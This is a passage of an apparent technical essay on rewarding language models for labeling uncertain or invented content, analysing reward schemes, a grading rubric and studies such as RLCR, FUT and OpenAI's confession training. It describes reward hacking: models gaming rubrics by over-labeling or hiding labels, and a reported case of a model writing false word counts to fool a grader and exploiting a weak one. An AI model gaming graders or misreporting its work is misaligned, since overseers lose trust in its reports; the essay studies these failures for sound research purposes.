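and let *p* be the chance that the model's answer is right. TruthRL and the other three-way rewards have no separate values for *b* and *c*.

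On average, a labeled guess earns *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*. This is more than the reward for refusing when

*p* > (*r* + *c*) / (*b* + *c*).

An unlabeled answer earns *pa* − (1 − *p*)*d*. Adding a label costs *a* − *b* if the answer is right and saves *d* − *c* if it is wrong, so the label pays when (1 − *p*)(*d* − *c*) is greater than *p*(*a* − *b*), which means

*p* < (*d* − *c*) / ((*a* − *b*) + (*d* − *c*)).

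A labeled guess is the best choice only between these two thresholds, and the ranking doesn't guarantee a gap between them. For example, an invented scheme that follows OpenAI's order could give 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for a labeled right answer, 0 for a refusal, −2 for a labeled wrong answer and −4 for an unlabeled wrong one. The threshold for guessing instead of refusing is then (0 + 2) / (0.5 + 2), or 0.8, and the threshold for dropping the label is (4 − 2) / (0.5 + 2), also 0.8, so there is no gap. The table shows the average reward for each choice, and its last column covers a variant in which a labeled wrong answer loses 1 point instead of 2.

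| Chance of being right | Refusal | Unlabeled answer | Labeled guess | Labeled guess, if a wrong one costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −1.5 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 70% | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 85% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.275 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Under the original scheme, a labeled guess is never strictly the best choice. The label halves both the reward and the penalty, so a labeled guess has half the expected score of the same answer without a label. If that score is negative, refusing is better, and if it is positive, answering without the label is better. A model that learned this scheme perfectly would refuse below 80% confidence, answer plainly above it and never need a label, even though the trainer had set a separate, intermediate reward and penalty for labeled guesses.

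When a refusal earns 0, a label must keep a larger share of the reward for a correct guess than of the penalty for a wrong one, so *b*/*a* must exceed *c*/*d*. More generally, when a refusal earns *r*, (*b* − *r*)(*d* − *c*) must exceed (*a* − *b*)(*r* + *c*). If a scoring rule fails this condition, changing any one of several values is enough to fix it.

| Change to the scheme | Labeling beats refusing above | Labeling beats not labeling below |
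|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Labeled wrong answer: −2 to −1 | 67% | 86% |
| Labeled right answer: 0.5 to 0.8 | 71% | 91% |
| Refusal: 0 to −0.5 | 60% | 80% |
| Unlabeled wrong answer: −4 to −8 | 80% | 92% |

These changes differ in which behavior labeled guesses replace. If the model loses 8 points for an unlabeled error, labeled guesses replace only plain answers, so the model refuses as often as before. If it loses half a point for a refusal, they replace only refusals. With a smaller penalty for labeled errors, they replace some of both. When the model's confidence is between 67% and 80%, it now guesses where it used to refuse, and between 80% and 86%, it labels answers that it used to state as fact. In theory, this gives the user more answers and fewer unlabeled errors, but also more labeled errors.

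The refusal penalty is the riskiest of these changes if the model hasn't learned to label. Without labels, the model has to choose between refusing and answering plainly, and a penalty of half a point lowers the threshold for a plain answer from 80% to 70%, which would produce more unlabeled fabrication. With labels available, the model labels those answers instead, and the threshold for a plain answer stays at 80%. This is another reason to fine-tune on labeled examples before using reinforcement learning. The reward for refusing also shouldn't fall too far. At −2, a refusal scores the same as a labeled error, and the model should guess even when it has no chance of being right. This might be acceptable for an estimate that someone asked for, but not for a question about a drug dose.

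The thresholds describe where training should end up, but individual updates can push the model away from them. Suppose GRPO uses the variant in which a labeled error scores −1, and it samples a labeled right answer, a labeled wrong answer, a refusal and an unlabeled wrong answer. The rewards are 0.5, −1, 0 and −4. The unlabeled wrong answer lowers the mean to −1.125, which is slightly below the labeled wrong answer's reward, so the update makes the labeled wrong answer more probable. The effect should fade as unlabeled errors become rarer, but a very large penalty for them can promote bad labeled guesses early in training.

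The formulas also assume that the model can roughly estimate *p*. If it gets half the questions right 95% of the time and the other half right 45% of the time, but can't distinguish the two groups, the best it can do is treat every question as having a 70% chance of a correct answer. In the same variant, it would then label everything, including answers that needed no label and guesses that it should have withheld.

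### A rubric for approximation requests

The five-outcome scheme suits questions with one right answer, but it fails for a reconstruction if the grader applies it to each detail. If there is a 5% chance that a burst pipe was the reason for the change of venue, a labeled mention of it scores −0.925 on average, even when a labeled error loses only 1 point. The model scores better by leaving out the pipe and every other invented detail, which reduces the email to the five notes. Comparing the whole draft with Dana's real email would be no better, since the chance of a match is close to zero.

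A reward for approximation requests should therefore depend on whether the model did the task, respected what the user supplied and identified what it added, not on whether the labeled inventions happen to be true. The rubric below is invented for illustration and hasn't been tested. A grader lists the specific details in the draft, such as names, dates, amounts and reasons, and checks each one against the notes, without needing the lost email.

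- Completion earns 1 point for a full email that the user could work with and 0.5 for one that merely strings the notes together.
- Fidelity earns 1 point, minus 0.5 for each detail in the notes that the draft omits or changes, but never less than 0.
- Label accuracy is the share of invented details that the response marks as guesses, plus the share of details from the notes that it doesn't mark as guesses, minus 1. If there are no invented details, the share for them counts as 1.
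- Each invented detail without a label costs 4 points.
- A refusal scores −1, whatever its wording.

The penalties are sized so that, for approximation requests, labeled guesses rank above refusals, and refusals above unlabeled fabrication. Completion, fidelity and label accuracy add up to at most 3 points, so a single unlabeled invention always puts a draft below a refusal. A full draft that labels all its inventions always scores at least 1, which puts it above a refusal.

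Suppose the draft contains the six details from the notes (sender, date, venue, deposit, headcount and tone) and two invented ones, the burst pipe and an offer to phone on Monday.

| Response | Completion | Fidelity | Label accuracy | Unlabeled inventions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels exactly the two inventions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Strings the notes together and invents nothing | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
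| Changes the deposit to £500 and labels all three inventions | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Labels all eight details as guesses | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Refuses | – | – | – | – | −1 |
| Labels the telephone call but not the pipe | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −4 | −1.5 |
| Labels both inventions only in fine print | 1 | 1 | 0 | −8 | −6 |

### How a model could game it

Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, describes such training as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what the trainer wants and gets. A rubric is one more approximation, so it is worth checking how a model could score well without being useful.

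The easiest way to game the score is to label everything as a guess. A model that marks all eight details this way never leaves an invention unlabeled, but its user can't tell that the deposit is certain. Label accuracy prevents this. The model gets full credit for marking the inventions and none for the details from the notes, so after the subtraction it scores 0, the same as a model that marks nothing. Without the subtraction, marking everything would earn half the available credit.

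That deterrent is fairly weak when the model is uncertain whether a detail came from the notes. Wrongly marking one of the six given details as a guess loses about 0.17 points, while failing to mark one of the two inventions loses 4.5. The model should therefore label any detail that it estimates has more than about a 4% chance of being invented. With five short notes in the prompt, it should rarely be uncertain, but with a fifty-page file it might often be, and each needless label would lose even fewer points. Cutting the penalty for an unlabeled invention from 4 points to 1 would raise the threshold to about 10%, but this draft would then score better than a refusal even with the burst pipe unlabeled.

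Factual questions have the same problem, and there the difference between *a* and *b* discourages needless labels. If right answers scored the same with or without a label, labeling would only reduce the penalty for errors, so the model should label every answer it wasn't certain of. Even at *b* = 0.95, with the other values of the original scheme, labeling gives a higher expected score up to a 97.6% chance of being right. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its examples. Prefacing a correct hash of "hello" with only "If I remember correctly" is a minor issue, while explaining that the model recalls the hash from programming tutorials, where it is widespread, is fully acceptable, presumably because the user learns something from the explanation. Needless caution also seems to irritate people. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, prompted by user feedback, would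 reduce unnecessary dead ends and caveats.

A model could also hide its labels. It might write the email as though Dana had supplied every detail, then add "some particulars are illustrative" below a long list of tips on writing to caterers. The penalty for unlabeled inventions prevents this only if the grader requires a label to name the invented detail and appear where the user will see it. The vague line "Please note that this may contain inaccuracies" must not count as a label. If it counted as a label for every detail, the draft would earn 2 points, and a model could earn them every time by adding one stock sentence.

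Automatically judging what a user will see is hard. A trainer could show the response to a second model, without the notes, and ask it which details are guesses. But a language model reads the last line of a long response as readily as the first, while a person may copy the email without scrolling down, leaving behind any label beneath the draft. A label inside the text, such as "[reason guessed] a burst pipe", gets copied with the draft but gives the user more to clean up before using it. A trainer could reasonably accept either kind of label as long as it is specific.

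A model might also guess when it has the answer in front of it. In the table, it changes the deposit from £400 to £500 and labels the new figure a guess. It loses half a point for fidelity and nothing else, because the labels are accurate and the email is complete. Without that penalty, a reward for labeled guesses could teach a model that it needn't read the notes carefully as long as it admits to guessing. On factual questions, a model might similarly guess when it could have looked the answer up. Suppose a search would raise its chance of being right from 70% to 95%. With labeled errors at −1, the labeled guess earns 0.05 on average and the plain answer after a search earns 0.75, so searching is better unless the trainer also penalizes time heavily. OpenAI likewise makes its ranking conditional on the model first using reasoning and tools to become more certain.

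The rubric's main weakness is that it can favor a model that invents nothing. A bare draft loses only half a point, on the completion score, and doesn't risk a 4-point penalty. If the grader misses more than about 6% of the labels on inventions, the bare draft scores higher on average than the full, honestly labeled one. Refusing also scores higher than the labeled draft if the grader misses more than 44% of the labels when there are two inventions, or 10% when there are ten. A grader biased against hedged text would favor refusal further. Longer reconstructions with more inventions therefore need a more reliable grader.

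The rubric also applies only to approximation requests. If the user asks exactly what Dana's email said, a carefully labeled draft would earn 3 points, although the right response is to decline to supply the wording. The trainer would therefore have to identify the type of request before grading any response, and score this one with the five-outcome scheme.

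## Training a model to mark its own uncertain answers

Guo and colleagues tested a scheme similar to the five-outcome scheme on factual questions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason step by step, write the word "uncertain" in angle brackets whenever it was unsure of a fact, and finish with a line giving its answer. The reward depended on whether that answer was right and whether the response contained a marker.

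| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 5 | −2 |
| Marker | 3.5 | 0 |

The model lost half a point for each marker after the second, up to 2 points in total, which discouraged it from scattering markers through its reasoning.

Marking an answer as uncertain lowers its score by 1.5 points if the answer is right and raises it by 2 if it is wrong, so marking improves the expected score when the chance of being right is below 2 / (1.5 + 2), or about 57%. At a 40% chance, for example, the expected score is 1.4 with a marker and 0.8 without one.

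Guo and colleagues give no reward for refusing. A response without an answer counts as wrong and earns at most 0, while a marked guess with any chance of being right earns more on average. The reward therefore favors guessing every time, even when the question asks for the MD5 hash of "gremlin", where OpenAI's Model Spec treats a guess as a violation. The trained model still sometimes declined. When asked where the founder of the National Women's Party was born, it identified Alice Paul, wrote that it couldn't find her birthplace, and put the marker where the answer should have been.

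### What the model learned to mark

The training set held 11,000 trivia-style questions. Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on worked examples. They then used GRPO, but sampled only one response per question and compared it with the rest of the batch. They also tried an earlier version of the reward, in which a marked right answer earned only 1 and an unmarked wrong answer lost only 1. With those values, marking an answer increases the expected reward only if its chance of being right is below 20%. The table compares the two versions on 1,100 held-out questions, in percent. The last column is calculated from the difference Guo and colleagues report between the marking rates for wrong and right answers.

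| Reward | Marking pays below | Correct | Responses marked | Wrong answers marked | Right answers marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, instructions only | – | 29.7 | 30.0 | 39.3 | 8 |
| Earlier version | 20 | 48.7 | 40.0 | 61.2 | 16 |
| Final version | 57 | 46.6 | 57.5 | 76.0 | 36 |

Raising the threshold from 20% to 57% added about 18 marked responses per 100, and about half of them were right. This roughly matches the arithmetic. If the model judges its chances reasonably well, the newly marked answers should have between a 20% and a 57% chance of being right, so a share of about half is plausible. Each additional error the marker caught therefore came with about one more needless warning. The comparison is suggestive at best, because each version had only one training run and the final one also added the penalty for repetition.

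Guo and colleagues report a larger increase on their development set, from 15.1% of wrong answers caught to 88.2%. These figures are for a marker combined with a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal state to determine whether a marked answer warrants a web search. The 88.2% is 576 of 653 wrong answers, which is hard to reconcile with their other counts. They list 649 marked answers on this set, of which 76.9%, or about 499, were wrong, so a probe that examines only marked answers can't send 576 wrong ones to a search. The starting figure of 15.1% also looks low compared with the 39.3% in the table. A rise from about 39% to 76% is the safer estimate.

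On six factual datasets, the reported rise is much smaller, from 37.97% to 58.70%. These figures must be shares of all responses, because adding the marked right answers (0.57% before training and 10.17% after) gives the share of all responses that carried a marker. Guo and colleagues mistakenly describe them as shares of the wrong answers. Dividing the figures by the error rates shows that the model marked 46% of its wrong answers before training and 82% after, which is close to the result for the held-out questions. It also marked 3% of its right answers before training and 36% after.

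More than a third of the correct answers therefore came with an uncertainty marker. In one, the model correctly answered that England last won the World Cup in 1966, then added a marker and a confused remark that the date was unclear because England hadn't won since. Users who often saw markers on correct answers might start to ignore them.

Markers are more informative on some questions than on others. On TriviaQA, the model marked 72% of its wrong answers and 23% of its right ones. On MuSiQue, whose questions require chaining several facts, it marked 95% of its wrong answers and 85% of its right ones. Only 6.6% of its MuSiQue answers were right, so marking nearly all of them earns the most reward. Those markers would tell a reader that the questions are hard for this model, but almost nothing about which answers to trust.

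Unmarked errors, the closest measure here to unlabeled fabrication, fell from 44% to 13% of all responses on the six datasets. Fabrication probably fell less, because many of the untrained model's errors were unfinished responses rather than false claims. Another limitation, shared with Zhang and colleagues' study of video models, is that the experiment didn't start from a model that refuses too much.

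### More right answers, or more finished ones?

Average accuracy on the six datasets rose from 17.67% to 28.53% after training, but learning to finish in the required format could account for the whole gain. The grader scores only the final answer line, which the model wrote in 58.90% of its responses before training and 99.93% after. Among responses with an answer line, about 30.0% were correct before training and 28.5% after.

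Finishing more answers may not explain all of the improvement, because the untrained model may have finished mostly the easier questions, which would inflate its 30.0%. By the same calculation, accuracy per finished answer rose from 28% to 41% on Natural Questions but fell from 35% to 28% on HotpotQA. Guo and colleagues argue that this kind of reinforcement learning can't add knowledge and can only make correct lines of reasoning the model already produces more likely.

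The training may not have added much ability to recognize errors. In a comparison by Guo and colleagues, a simple classifier that read the untrained model's internal states flagged 86% of wrong answers and, by the reported rates, 28% of right ones. Their trained system flagged 88% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones. Much of the information was already in the model, and training got the model to express it in its answers. This is still useful because most users can't inspect a model's internal states.

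### Rewarding an honest probability

A marker shows only that the model's confidence fell below some threshold. Guo and colleagues also trained a version of the model to end each answer with a number *q* between 0 and 1, the stated chance that the answer was right. The reward was 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one.

This reward is highest on average when the model states its true chance of being right. If that chance is *p*, the average reward is

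*p*(2*q* − *q*²) + (1 − *p*)(−*q*²) = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The model can't change *p*² by stating a different number, and (*q* − *p*)² is never negative. The average is therefore highest when *q* = *p*, and any misstatement lowers the average by the square of the error. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, the average is 0.49 when it states 0.7, 0.40 when it states 1 and 0.45 when it states 0.5.

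A reward is a proper scoring rule if a model earns the most on average by stating its true confidence. Many natural-looking rewards don't qualify. The main text of Guo and colleagues gives a simple reward of *q* for a right answer and −*q* for a wrong one, where *q* is the model's stated confidence, although their proofs and their comparison of rewards use the squared version. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the simple reward averages (2*p* − 1)*q*. A model that was 51% sure would therefore do best to state 100% confidence, and one that was 49% sure would do best to state 0%.

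Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, arrived at the same squared reward in a different way. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence *q* and that 1 or 0. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (*q* − 1)² = 2*q* − *q*², and a wrong one earns −*q*².

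Without the point for being right, a model unsure of its answer would score better by being wrong on purpose. Suppose a trainer used only the Brier score, and the model's best answer had a 60% chance of being right. Giving that answer and stating 0.6 would lose 0.24 on average, while giving an absurd answer and stating 0 would lose nothing. With the extra point, the 60% answer earns 0.36 on average and the absurd one still earns 0. In general, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p*² on average if the model states *p* honestly, so the model should always choose the answer most likely to be right.

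Adding a bonus for correctness does not repair every proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, a common alternative, the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches certainty. Damani and colleagues prove that no fixed bonus is large enough to make the answer more likely to be correct always score higher. With a bonus of 1, an answer that has a 50% chance of being correct and states 50% confidence averages about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer that states zero confidence scores 0.

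RLCR doesn't favor refusing either. If a refusal scores 0, a guess with an honest confidence estimate never scores less on average, even when the confidence is very low. The reward therefore can't teach a model that it shouldn't guess on some questions.

### How well the numbers work

In Guo and colleagues' main calibration test, the model's average stated confidence fell from 87% to 40%, much closer to its accuracy of about 36%. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across answers grouped by stated confidence, fell from 0.383 to 0.049. Across five datasets, the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Confidence in the middle of the scale was less reliable. In a test of 500 questions, answers with a stated confidence between 50% and 70% were right only 38% of the time.

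Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs of text. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs that held the answer, so that the model would have varying amounts of the information it needed. The model wrote an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and then its confidence in the answer. The table compares RLCR with training that rewarded only correctness, and with a separate model that they trained to judge the answers of the correctness-only model. Training did not use the six other datasets.

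| Method | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other datasets: correct | Six other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR made the model's confidence far more accurate, and the model still answered almost as many questions correctly. MIT EECS's announcement, *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, claims that RLCR cut calibration error by up to 90%. That fits HotpotQA, but on unfamiliar datasets the error fell by only about half, leaving an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the model could still be highly confident in answers that contradicted each other.

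Low calibration error doesn't guarantee a useful label. A model that stated 62% after every HotpotQA answer would have almost no calibration error, but its user couldn't tell the good answers from the bad. Its Brier score would be about 0.24, and RLCR's was only a little better at 0.21 (lower is better). RLCR gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For comply-and-label training, separating right answers from wrong ones matters at least as much as calibration.

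The reward accounted for most of the improvement in calibration. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip its written analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the model trained with the plain reward to write such an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Following the advice to fine-tune on labeled examples before reinforcement learning may lower a model's accuracy on unrelated tasks. In an experiment on mathematics, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 500 solutions with analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, before training it with RLCR. Calibration improved on mathematics and on five unrelated datasets. But accuracy on the unrelated datasets was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the fine-tuning and 47.8% for the untrained model. Damani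 and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget other skills. A trainer who follows the advice would therefore need to test unrelated abilities afterward.

A single probability also wouldn't help much with the lost email. An honest model would put a number close to zero under every full draft, and the user still couldn't tell which details came from her notes.

### A separate report, scored only for honesty

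*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a method for training a model to report on what it has just done. After the model answers, it receives a system message (an instruction from the operator, not the user) to write a report, which OpenAI calls a confession. In the report, the model lists the instructions and goals its answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate grader scores the report for completeness and accuracy, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer.

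A model that cheated on a task can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn a second one for reporting it. Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI compare this to an anonymous tip line in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Separating the two rewards removes a conflict in the marker experiment, where the model loses 1.5 points for marking a right answer and so has some reason to withhold the marker.

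OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model from 2025, in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to report it in 4.4% of cases. As worded, that is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so it doesn't show how many violations went unreported. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, gives a more useful breakdown for five tests of hallucination:

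| | Reported a hallucination | Reported none |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The figures add up to only 95.3%, and the summary doesn't account for the rest. On these figures, the model reported 93% of its hallucinations, but also reported one after 21% of the answers that contained none. Guo and colleagues' marker caught fewer errors and wrongly flagged more correct answers. This comparison doesn't show that the separate report made the difference, because GPT-5 Thinking is far more capable than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the tests had little in common. According to the same summary, the model confessed to less than half of its misbehavior in one of the 12 evaluations.

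One of OpenAI's examples shows why it might help to score the report separately. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without making sure the counts were correct, which OpenAI interprets as an attempt to trick the grader. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement. The numbers were also labels, but false ones, and the reward for the letter gave the model an incentive to write them.

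OpenAI also deliberately used a weak grader, which the model could fool, for both answers and confessions. The model learned to exploit it, and its answers got worse, as measured by a stronger grader. But its confessions became more accurate, until it reported nearly all its failures to comply. OpenAI thinks this happened because a true account backed by evidence is usually easier to write than a false one that will convince a grader. This might not hold for a model that is better at predicting what a grader will accept. A report that nothing went wrong can also be as hard to check as the answer itself.

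OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept and says most missed confessions came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't detected. That limit applies to any label that depends on a model's self-knowledge. But a model that invents a burst pipe has the five notes in front of it, so it should recognize the pipe as an addition more easily than it would recognize a false memory about show jumping.

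### Where to put the label

In the lost-email example, the methods would produce quite different labels.

| Method | Possible label for the burst pipe |
|---|---|
| Marker during the reasoning | The model marks the step where it looks for a reason for the change of venue and finds none in the notes. |
| Probability after the answer | "Chance that this matches Dana's email: less than 1%." |
| Separate report | "Goal: identify anything not in the notes. Not met. The burst pipe is invented." |

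The marker shows where the doubt arose, but it doesn't name the doubtful detail. It also sits in the reasoning, which many chatbots hide or condense, so the user may never see it. Guo and colleagues designed it mainly for a program that decides when to search for more information. The marker can appear only if the model reasons before answering. When asked which sport has positions called driver, bucket, hole and point, the trained model immediately answered "golf" instead of water polo, with no marker.

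A label written after the answer can take the whole answer into account. When Guo and colleagues used each signal to determine whether the model should run a search, the final probability worked slightly better than the marker. With the probability, the model answered 41.6% of questions correctly and searched on 48.1% of them, compared with 40.9% and 61.4% with the marker. Training the model to state a probability also barely changed its internal representations, while training it to use the marker changed the later layers considerably. These larger changes might make side effects on other tasks more likely, but Guo and colleagues tested both versions only on factual questions.

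The separate report is the only one of these formats with room to name each invented detail and explain where it came from. But OpenAI's version would not improve the email itself. The model could still earn full reward for a draft that presented the pipe as fact, and the user would learn that the pipe was invented only if the operator requested the report and showed it to her. Comply-and-label training would therefore need to keep penalizing unlabeled inventions in the draft, even if it also rewarded an honest report. An operator could then compare the report with the draft and use the note beneath the draft to list any inventions left unlabeled. If reports contained false admissions as often as they did in OpenAI's hallucination tests, some of those added labels would cast doubt on details the user had supplied herself.

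## Labels in ordinary language: Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

A label can also be an ordinary phrase, such as "probably" or "I think". Models already use such phrases without special training, but they are a poor guide to which answers are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five models with downloadable weights: Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. The questions were mostly about trivia, geography, medicine and common misconceptions. Each had a complete version and one that lacked a key detail. For example, one question asked for Geronimo's tribe, and its incomplete version asked for the tribe of "this chief".

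The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but the models hedged so rarely that discarding every hedged answer would cut the error rate only from about 44% to 40%. When a question was incomplete, the models asked for the missing detail or declined 33.7% of the time, and otherwise guessed. Only 5.7% of those guesses stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong guesses on incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

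The 75.3% figure probably overstates how often the models gave no warning, because Sadi and colleagues counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but grouped "likely" with plain statements. They also told the models to be concise and turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting, so the models may hedge differently in everyday use.

### Adding phrases to the model's own answers

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, introduced Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), which trains a model to hedge its answers while leaving the answers themselves alone. It is the closest tested form of adding labels without teaching new content. The trainer

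1. samples ten answers to each question from the model
2. checks, for each answer, what share of the other nine don't contradict it, and treats that share as the model's confidence
3. looks up the share on a nine-step scale of phrases, from "impossible" to "certain", based on research into how people understand such words
4. adds the phrase to the answer, either by having another model weave it into the sentence or by appending a short sentence such as "It is likely"
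5. fine-tunes the model on the results.

Suppose the question is when a town's library opened, and the model answers 1923 five times, 1921 twice, 1926 twice and 1894 once.

| Sampled answer | Agreement among the other nine | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| 1923 (five times) | 4 of 9 | "It is possible that the library opened in 1923." |
| 1921 (twice) | 1 of 9 | "It is almost impossible that the library opened in 1921." |
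| 1926 (twice) | 1 of 9 | "It is almost impossible that the library opened in 1926." |
| 1894 (once) | 0 of 9 | "It is impossible that the library opened in 1894." |

All ten answers go into the training set, so the trained model should still say 1923 about half the time. The trainer never needs to know when the library opened. FUT takes its labels from the model it is about to train, so if the answers stay the same, the labels should remain roughly valid. This largely avoids the problem of outdated labels, which Gao and colleagues saw in R-Tuning. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes the same problem in fixed training data generally.

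Eikema and colleagues trained three small models, OLMo2 7B, OLMo2 13B and Tülu3 8B, on 5,654 questions from PopQA. On a single GPU, preparing the data took 15 hours and each fine-tuning run took about two and a half hours.

Each answer's score is 1 minus the gap between how confident it sounds and how often other samples agree with it. An unhedged "1923" sounds 100% confident but has 44% agreement, so it scores 0.44. The same answer hedged with "It is possible" sounds roughly 50% confident, so it scores about 0.94. The overall faithfulness score gives equal weight to each level of agreement. A perfect model scores 1, and a model whose wording is unrelated to its agreement scores 0.5. The table gives the results for OLMo2 13B.

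| Version | Faithfulness: PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Correct: PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
| Untrained, asked to express uncertainty | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 24.9% | 48.0% | 69.2% |
| FUT, phrase woven in | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |
| FUT, phrase appended | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 23.1% | 41.1% | 64.9% |

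Training helped far more than prompting for hedges, and it also improved results on two datasets not used in training. On PopQA, working the uncertainty phrase into the answer raised OLMo2 7B's score to 0.79 and Tülu3's to 0.71. Appending the phrase to Tülu3's answers did no better than prompting.

The answers themselves changed little. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. Eikema and colleagues also compared 20 samples per question from before and after training. The mix of answers differed only slightly more than between two batches from the original model.

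Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) later applied FUT to two other models in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* and tested them on ten datasets, including mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy stayed at 31%, but Qwen3-8B's fell from 55% to 38%. They were comparing FUT with their own method, so the test isn't neutral, but a 17-point fall is still a serious side effect. FUT's short targets may have caused it by teaching Qwen to answer without working through the problem.

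### When a hedge becomes a denial

FUT's phrases can turn what should be a labeled guess into a confident denial, a flaw that the faithfulness score doesn't detect. "It is impossible that the library opened in 1894" confidently claims that the library did not open in 1894, when the model's only grounds are that it usually gave another year. On PopQA, the woven-in version of OLMo2 13B labeled 34% of its own answers impossible and another 20% almost impossible. Appending the phrase makes the contradiction more obvious, as in "The library opened in 1894. It is impossible."

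The accuracy figures don't show this either, because Eikema and colleagues counted a response as correct if it contained the right answer anywhere. If the library did open in 1894, the denial would count as a correct answer. They also tried another scale, from "highly improbable" to "definite", which scored slightly better for faithfulness, at 0.80. But a model using its lowest phrases still tells the reader to reject the answer. "My guess is 1894, but I would probably give a different year if you asked again" would express the same low agreement and still offer the guess.

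FUT also wouldn't fix fabrication-averse refusal. Its targets come from what the model already writes, so a model that usually refuses would produce mostly refusals to train on. The confidence measure could overrate a rare answer, because a refusal doesn't contradict anything. If the model refused to name a year in nine samples and answered 1894 in the tenth, a strict reading of the rule would give 1894 full confidence and label it "certain". To use FUT on such a model, a trainer would first have to obtain real attempts at the task, then leave refusals out of the confidence calculation.

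### A faithful label can miss an error

A label can be faithful, meaning it reflects the model's own uncertainty, and it can help the reader predict which answers are likely to be wrong. A label with one of these properties doesn't always have the other. Yona and colleagues define faithfulness by whether the model would repeat its answer. If the model says it is confident, it would probably give the same answer again, and if it says it is uncertain, it might well give a conflicting one.

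Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each.

| Question | Sampled answers | Faithful label | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney, ten times | "It is certain." | Canberra |
| When did the library open? | 1923 five times, other years five times | "It is possible." | 1923 |

Both labels are faithful, but a reader who relied on them would trust the wrong answer and doubt the right one. Yona and colleagues call the first case an "honest mistake", which can be corrected by improving the model's knowledge but not by improving its labels. To predict the error, a trainer would need information from outside the model, such as known answers to similar questions. If these showed that the model's unanimous answers about capitals were right 80% of the time, "80% likely" would be a well-calibrated label for all of them, but it wouldn't identify Sydney as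 one of the wrong answers.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such mistakes in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 more sampled answers all agreed with it. On science questions, other errors became much rarer as models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

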